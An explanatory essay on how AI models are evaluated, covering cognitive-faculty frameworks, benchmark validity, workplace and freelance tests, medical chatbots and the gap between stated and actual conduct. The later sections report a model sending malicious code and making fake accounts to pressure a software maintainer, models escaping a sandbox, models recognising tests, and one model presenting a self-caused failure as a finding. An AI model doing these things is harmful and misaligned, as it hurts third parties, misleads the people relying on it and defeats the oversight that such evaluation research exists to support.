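Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but if every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5 in people and scores follow a bell curve, only about one person in eleven would score above the median on all ten. Such a system would be more evenly capable than most people, even if it were only slightly above average on each faculty.

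The framework is mainly a plan, and the profiles in the paper are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a public competition to design tests for five of the faculties. The researchers also admit that a test may not isolate the faculty it is named after, and that they still need evidence linking the faculties to real-world performance.

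### Performance or process

A model that keeps a file of notes about its user and reads it before every conversation can repeat last week's shopping list. Burnell and colleagues would have good reason to count this as memory, because they assess what a system can do, not how it does it. They point out that the distinction between short-term and long-term memory comes from research on human brains and may not apply to AI.

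Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength to make up for an ability it lacks, for example by putting a long history in the prompt because it cannot store new memories, or by searching the web because it cannot reliably recall facts. They say such workarounds create a false impression of generality. Both frameworks come from human psychology, but applying them to the same system could lead to different conclusions about whether it has a memory.

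This disagreement is partly about the word "intelligence". If it refers to performance, any model that reliably does what intelligent people do is intelligent, regardless of the method it uses. But if it refers to the process behind the performance, even a perfect score doesn't show that the model is intelligent, because the model could be like Block's hypothetical machine, which held conversations by looking them up in a list.

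Knowing how a system reaches its answers is also useful to people who care only about results, because it helps them predict what the system will do in untested cases. Mitchell describes a neural network that was very accurate at recognising malignant skin lesions in photographs. It relied partly on rulers, which appeared more often in pictures of malignant lesions. A test made of similar pictures would not have revealed this, but the network could go wrong in a clinic that photographed every lesion with a ruler, or none. Evaluators who don't know how a system reaches its answers have to test many more kinds of cases.

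The process view also has a problem, because people can solve the same matrix puzzle in different ways. One person may rotate the shapes mentally while another puts the rule into words, and psychologists give both the same credit. Anyone who denies a model that credit because of its process has to explain which differences in process matter and why.

### Which comparisons need invariance

Sühr and colleagues object to treating a model's score on a human test as a measure of how much of a human trait the model has. They accept that benchmarks can rank models, and that comparing models with people on the same test can be a useful way to learn what models can do. Their argument is therefore narrower than their paper's title, which is a call to stop giving AI human tests.

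Researchers can say that GPT-6 Astra solved all 35 of Mensa Norway's puzzles, and that few people can, without establishing measurement invariance. To say that it is better than most people at puzzles of this kind, they would need new puzzles and a representative human sample, but still not invariance. They would need invariance to say that it has more fluid intelligence than most people, because that is a claim about the trait behind the scores. Similarly, people can say that a calculator is better than anyone at long division without settling whether it has mathematical ability.

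By this standard, an "IQ of 151" is acceptable shorthand for the number of puzzles a model solved, apart from the problems with the norms. Nobody has shown that the puzzles measure the same trait in models as in people, so the score does not support a claim about how intelligent the model is.

Hendrycks and colleagues make both kinds of claim. Their definition does not depend on invariance when it is read as a list of tasks that a well-educated adult can do, and a low score in one domain is useful information whatever causes it. But they also say they are investigating whether AI systems have the same underlying abilities as people. Answering that question requires invariance, and they report no test of it.

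Burnell and colleagues mostly avoid claims about underlying traits, but in constructing their profiles they assume that the tasks within a faculty belong together. If a model does very well on half of the attention tasks and very badly on the rest, its attention score will hide the difference, just as an overall IQ would. Evaluators could use the same data to detect this problem if they tested enough different models and published the results for each task as well as for each faculty.

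## Whether test scores predict performance outside the test

A test score can be useful even if nobody knows what trait it reflects. An employer can check a test's predictive validity, or how well it predicts who will do the job well, by comparing applicants' scores with their later performance. The same check for models requires only data on how models with different scores perform outside the test, even if the test works differently in models than in people.

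### How well cognitive tests predict job performance

For more than twenty years, psychologists usually put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51, a figure from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In 2022, Paul Sackett and three colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31. In 2024, Sackett's group published another analysis, using only data from this century, and estimated the correlation at 0.22.

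Researchers disagree partly about how to correct the raw correlation, which was only 0.16 in the 2024 analysis. They adjust such figures upward for two reasons. Supervisors' ratings, the usual measure of performance, are unreliable, which hides part of any real link. Studies of current employees also leave out rejected applicants, so scores vary less and the correlation shrinks. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had overcorrected for the second problem, because many of the employees had not been hired on the basis of the test. In-Sue Oh and colleagues replied in 2023 that employers may have chosen those employees for qualities related to the test, in which case 0.31 is too low. The further drop to 0.22 comes mainly from newer data. Sackett's group suggests that the correlation fell because manufacturing jobs dominated the older studies and work now depends more on dealing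 with other people.

The table translates the three estimates. The last column takes two random applicants and assumes that scores and performance follow bell curves.

| Estimate | Correlation | Share of variation in performance | Chance that the higher scorer is the better worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | 0.51 | 26% | 67% |
| Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | 0.31 | 10% | 60% |
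| Sackett's group, 2024 | 0.22 | 5% | 57% |

Even at the lowest figure, a test helps an employer who hires hundreds of people, but it predicts little about any one of them. In the 2022 review, structured interviews predicted performance better than cognitive tests did, with a correlation of 0.42. In these interviews, as in a well-run oral exam, every applicant gets the same questions and the interviewer marks the answers against a fixed scheme.

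### Why the human figure does not apply to models

If the correlation of 0.22 held for models, an IQ of 151, which is 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, would predict job performance 3.4 × 0.22 = 0.75 standard deviations above average. That is better than about 77 per cent of workers, which is much less impressive than the IQ score itself, reached by about one person in 3,000.

There is no reason to expect the correlation between people's test scores and their job performance to hold for language models. The correlation describes differences among people, who share many abilities that the test does not measure. Suppose a job requires solving problems and keeping track of a project for a month. If all the human applicants can keep track, only problem-solving separates good workers from bad ones, so a puzzle test predicts who will do well. A model that solves every puzzle but loses track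 after a day would get the top score and fail at the job.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, points out that AI is also much easier to specialise than a person. Researchers have built programs just to solve IQ problems, and a developer can raise a model's total by training it for one subtest at a time. Chen also cites contamination as a reason for doubt. These are good reasons not to apply the human figure to models, but only data from models can show whether their scores predict performance outside the test.

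### Predicting one benchmark from the others

The easiest data to get are scores on other tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a July 2026 leaderboard of twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and tasks that require software tools. The leaderboard had enough scores for 421 model configurations (each is one model at one reasoning setting), but only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

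Models that did well on academic benchmarks also did well on economic ones. The average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another, and they did not form a separate factor. A buyer can therefore infer a good deal about a model's score on a work benchmark from its general standing.

Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Three factors predicted the hidden scores slightly better than a single general index. The squared error fell by 0.037, with scores scaled to a variance of 1, so the three factors explained about an extra 4 per cent of the variation between models. The gain appeared with linear methods, which fitted best, but with methods based on decision trees the single index predicted better. Academic benchmarks showed the gain too,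 so it was not specific to economic ones.

This shows only that scores on one test predict scores on another. An economic benchmark still has fixed tasks and a marking scheme, and a company can train a model for it as for any other exam. Some of the correlation also comes from release dates, which accounted for about half the variation in the main factor.

Narrower tests have a less consistent record. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examines whether commonsense tests predict performance on language tasks that depend on context, after accounting for a model's size and its results on other tests. The researchers checked the predictions on model families they had left out. Some commonsense scores improved the predictions and others did not. Revised versions of the tests, meant to fix faults in the originals, ranked the models in nearly the same order and predicted little better. Corrections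 to Humanity's Last Exam also left the order of the models unchanged, so correcting a test's answer key makes its scores more accurate but does not necessarily make them better predictors of performance elsewhere.

### Benchmarks drawn from occupations

A test that resembles a job should better predict performance in that job. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that about 40 per cent of benchmarking effort goes into topics such as mathematics and coding, although related occupations make up 3.5 per cent of American jobs. They wrote new benchmarks based on the US Department of Labor's catalogue of 1,016 occupations, using real questions people had asked chatbots where they could and questions generated by a language model elsewhere.

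Wan and colleagues then compared the results with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks that workers in 44 occupations supplied. Their occupation tests predicted models' GDPval scores for the same occupations better than general benchmarks did, but the comparison covered only ten models. For the 20 activities that had both real and generated questions, scores on the two sets correlated at 0.67 on average. A single correlation of that size from ten models is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over 20 activities reduces this uncertainty less than it might seem to, because every activity uses the same ten models.

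The same study also simulated workers using a chatbot to estimate how much time models could save. It estimated substantial savings on at least half the tasks in 47 per cent of occupations. Yet for 79 per cent of the tasks with large predicted savings, Anthropic's published data showed little use of Claude. Some workers may use another company's model, and others may not have discovered the benefit yet. The simulations also suggest that privacy rules and company software that a chatbot cannot access are obstacles. A test score would not reflect any of these obstacles, even if the test imitated the work well.

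### Models on Epoch AI's own work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six models on real work instead of an imitation of it. The models did tasks that staff at the researchers' own group regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They had to find the context and use the tools themselves, and the researchers marked the results against a list of the requirements they set for employees.

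Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, each meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They were also the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index in Lee's comparison, so the index correctly predicted the leaders. Readers could not have told from the index that Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

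In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the output limit too low for them to finish their answers. This caused 22 per cent of the runs to return nothing, which GPT-6 Astra presented as an important finding about the models. A researcher who trusted that report would have been worse off than with no report. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of the group's charts, but it put so much into its own charts that their point was hard to see. Both models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

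Hong tested six newer models in November, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and again none met the standard. Claude Fable 5.2 fell short even though it had raised the record on the index by about a third of a year's normal progress.

A simple calculation helps explain how a model can improve so much on benchmarks without completing a task. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. A rubric score measures that probability, but an employer needs all 20 requirements met, and the chance of that is the same probability raised to the 20th power.

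| Requirements met on average | Tasks with all 20 met |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real requirements are not independent, and a reviewer may forgive a small fault. But the pattern suggests that steady progress on a rubric could produce almost no usable work for a long time and then a lot quickly. This has already happened with basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable one at the first attempt, so the researchers removed that task from the evaluation and now partly automate it. Removing solved tasks also keeps the average score down, so a later score of 65 per cent on the remaining tasks would represent better work than 65 per cent does today.

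The tasks come from one small organisation, whose own staff set the standard, but they resemble a job more closely than any benchmark in the index does.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index applies the all-or-nothing standard to real freelance jobs, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, that clients had paid professionals to do. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and count a project as successful only if the AI's version is at least as good.

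Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent at the benchmark's release had a success rate of 2.5 per cent. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3. If all four figures come from the benchmark's 240 projects, they correspond to 6, 38, 20 and 15 successes. Fable 5's lead is therefore convincing, but the five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could be luck. The newer models also ran with better software around them, so the improvement may not come entirely from the models.

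A reader of Hong and colleagues' article pointed out that GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 on the ten-domain definition of AGI but completed only 1.7 per cent of the freelance projects. Many readers would have expected more than four successes from it, although the two percentages measure different things and the AGI score was never meant to forecast the share of projects completed. According to the same reader, about 46 per cent of the failures on the index were work of poor quality and 36 per cent were incomplete or unusable files. A written exam would rarely expose the second kind of failure, because the examiner supplies the format of the answer.

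### Rating what each question demands

An average score also says nothing about which tasks a model will fail. If a model gets 80 per cent on a mathematics exam, the best guess for every question on it is 80 per cent, whether the question is trivial or nearly impossible. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, developed a method that makes a separate prediction for each question:

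1. A language model rates how much each question demands on 18 scales, from 0 for nothing to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two record how unusual the question is and how much work it contains.
2. The model under test answers 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.
3. For each scale, the researchers find the level at which the model succeeds half the time, and call that its ability.
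4. A small program learns from the ratings which questions the model gets right. It also receives an estimate of how easy each question is to guess.
5. For a new question, the language model supplies the ratings and the program gives a probability of success.

In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and goes away. Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 on a scale for understanding other minds and 0 on a scale for quantitative reasoning. A model with an ability of only 2 on the first scale will probably fail, however good it is at arithmetic. Researchers can therefore use the ratings to explain a failure as well as predict it.

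Zhou and colleagues rate the amount of work in a question separately from the mathematical ability it requires, which keeps them from mistaking a slip in a long task for a lack of skill. Test makers commonly make questions harder just by adding work. For example, they can combine ten easy sums into one question and give credit only if all ten answers are right. More models will fail that question, even though it requires no more mathematical ability than the separate sums.

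To measure accuracy, take one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong. The program should give the first a higher probability of success, and the share of such pairs in which it does so is called the AUROC. A coin flip gets 0.5, as does a forecaster who gives every question the model's average score. The researchers tested 15 models:

| Questions to predict | AUROC | Average error in the probabilities |
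|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Tasks the program had never seen | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Benchmarks it had never seen | 0.75 | 4 points |

On familiar tasks, a version of Meta's Llama that the researchers had trained on the full text of the questions did as well as the program that used ratings. Training Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor, while training the ratings program took four seconds on a laptop chip. On unseen tasks the ratings program did slightly better (0.81 against 0.79), and on unseen benchmarks Llama's predictions got much worse. The ratings seem to capture aspects of difficulty that apply across tests, whereas a program that reads the text partly learns patterns specific to particular tests.

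The last row matters most for anyone using a model for new work, and it shows that the program still ranks one pair in four in the wrong order. Predictions for models that reason at length lost the most accuracy. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models often succeeded even at level 5. The strongest of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, so the shortage would be much worse for the models of late 2026. The questions also included few tasks in which a model acts over many steps, as jobs require. The method is the best available way to predict single answers, but its accuracy on work such as a freelance project is unknown.

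The ratings can also save money. *Scales++* (2025) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate a benchmark's questions on 16 of the scales, then uses those ratings to choose a small subset that can replace the full benchmark.

### Medical chatbots and their users

All these studies predict what a model does on its own, but in practice a person often decides what to tell the model and what to do with the reply. Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford and colleagues tested this kind of use in a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026).

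Doctors wrote ten short stories, each about a person with a health problem. The researchers asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine being that person, name the conditions that might be responsible, and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

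When the researchers gave the stories directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 per cent. The control group named a relevant condition in about 47 per cent of cases, so having a chatbot made people worse at identifying conditions and no better at deciding what to do.

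The transcripts show information getting lost in both directions. Users often left out symptoms given in the story. The models' responses usually included a relevant condition, but also wrong ones, and users did not reliably pick the right one. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in similar terms, and one received advice to seek emergency care while the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

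Bean and colleagues also found that scores on medical exam questions did not predict these failures. Conversations in which another language model played the patient did not predict them either, because the simulated patients used the advice better than real people did. Case exams like VivaBench and the one that MAI-DxO took may miss similar failures, since a program plays the patient and answers clearly.

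The participants were not ill, and people frightened by real symptoms might read replies more or less carefully than they did. All three models date from 2024, and later ones may respond with questions about missing symptoms more often, which could close part of the gap. Higher exam scores alone would not show this, since the 2024 models could already give the correct answers, so the experiment would have to be repeated with current models.

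The user's own knowledge probably matters as well. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and the health-care provider Penda Health at 15 clinics in Nairobi, clinicians with a tool based on GPT-4o made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors than colleagues without it. The tool read their notes and warned them of possible mistakes, so they did not have to describe their problem to a chatbot. The same model, with the same exam score, can therefore help in one arrangement and not in another.

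### Mathematics exams and open problems

Exam scores might have been expected to predict the AI results in mathematics that came in 2026. In August 2025, Fortnow thought that GPT-5 would probably pass his oral exam, but he saw little significant original research from models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis that the user djbinder posted on LessWrong in early December 2026, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. It counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than the total for 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

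Most exam scores did not usefully predict the increase in original results. GPT-5 solved about 95 per cent of the problems on the 2025 AIME, the American school contest, when Fortnow saw so little research. A near-perfect AIME score was therefore compatible with hardly any original results in 2025 and with a very large number a year later. IQ puzzles were no better as predictors, because GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 150 on Mensa Norway's test was already one point below the maximum.

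Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 tracked performance outside the test better. Its problems are close to research in difficulty, although each has a known answer that software can check. Epoch AI reported a record of 31 per cent in January 2026, for GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives that model's score as 98 per cent and says the model had already helped to solve long-open problems. The record of 31 per cent left room for scores to rise, and they rose steeply over roughly the months in which the research results arrived.

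The score of 31 per cent was a signal, but nobody could have used it to predict when models would produce research results. That would have required knowing what research a model with that score could do, and before 2026 there were no cases to learn from. By the time a model scored 98 per cent, research results were already appearing. OpenAI also has access to part of the test, and Epoch AI has since replaced its first version, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable.

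Models can solve famous problems yet fail to produce an acceptable chart. One likely explanation is that failed attempts matter less in proving theorems than in office work. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of proving a theorem in one attempt. In 500 independent attempts, it has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and a program that checks proofs can find the successful one. This is pass@k with a very large k. An office needs something closer to pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, because no program can pick the one good research plan out of 500, and a person could write a plan in less time than it would take to read them all. An exam with one attempt per question and an averaged score measures neither pass@k nor pass^k.

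This also suggests that exam scores will underestimate models most in fields where a computer can easily check the answer. But even 500 attempts will fail if a proof requires an idea that the model never produces.

### What a model answers and what it does

Even a test score that perfectly predicted a model's abilities would not show how the model will use them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access and was running without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

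The institute later replayed the situation and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make attacks rarer. Yet when asked separately about such an attack, the model often answered that it would be harmful, which would have earned full marks on a written ethics exam.

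An answer like this is weak evidence of behaviour for three reasons. First, the question points to the moral issue, whereas a model in the middle of a long task has to notice it unprompted. Second, refusing to attack in the replay meant giving up the goal the model had been working towards, but condemning an attack in reply to a question interferes with no goal. Third, developers train models on many questions about right and wrong, and the habit of answering them well may not extend to a task that looks like ordinary programming.

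People show the same gap. In the early 1930s, a time of strong prejudice, the American sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple. Only one of the about 250 hotels and restaurants they visited turned them away. When he later asked these businesses by letter whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than 90 per cent of those that replied said no. The letter and the visit were different situations, and the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who met the guests. A question and a task are also different situations for a model, even though the same system handles both.

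A correct answer is still useful because it rules out ignorance as the cause of bad conduct, just as a correct definition of a Nash equilibrium rules out one reason a model might fail to find an equilibrium. A model that saw nothing wrong with the attack would be even more worrying, because it would lack the knowledge needed to hold back.

### Models that recognise a test

The obvious remedy is to watch what models do instead of asking them, but this works only if they behave the same way when nobody is testing them. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 10 per cent of real tasks, but in only 1 per cent of the cases that it takes for a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, evaluators will measure a rate of

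0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

which is less than a fifth of the real one. Running more tests of the same kind would make the figure more precise without making it more accurate.

Models now often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a version of Claude Mythos 5.2, examined before its release, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of its conduct) in 96 per cent of cases. That percentage alone does not show whether the model behaves differently in tests than in real use. The model may consider the possibility without acting on it, or it might be suspicious in real use too, in which case its behaviour would not differ much.

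This uncertainty affects good results most. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weak sandbox, a closed-off area they were supposed to stay in. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

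The replays of the July incident have the same problem. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, and their output more often stated that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, or better at detecting tests. To separate these explanations, an evaluator could compare attack rates between runs where a model mentions a test and runs where it does not. That comparison would miss cases where a model suspects a test without mentioning it, so evaluators would also need to examine records of ordinary use.
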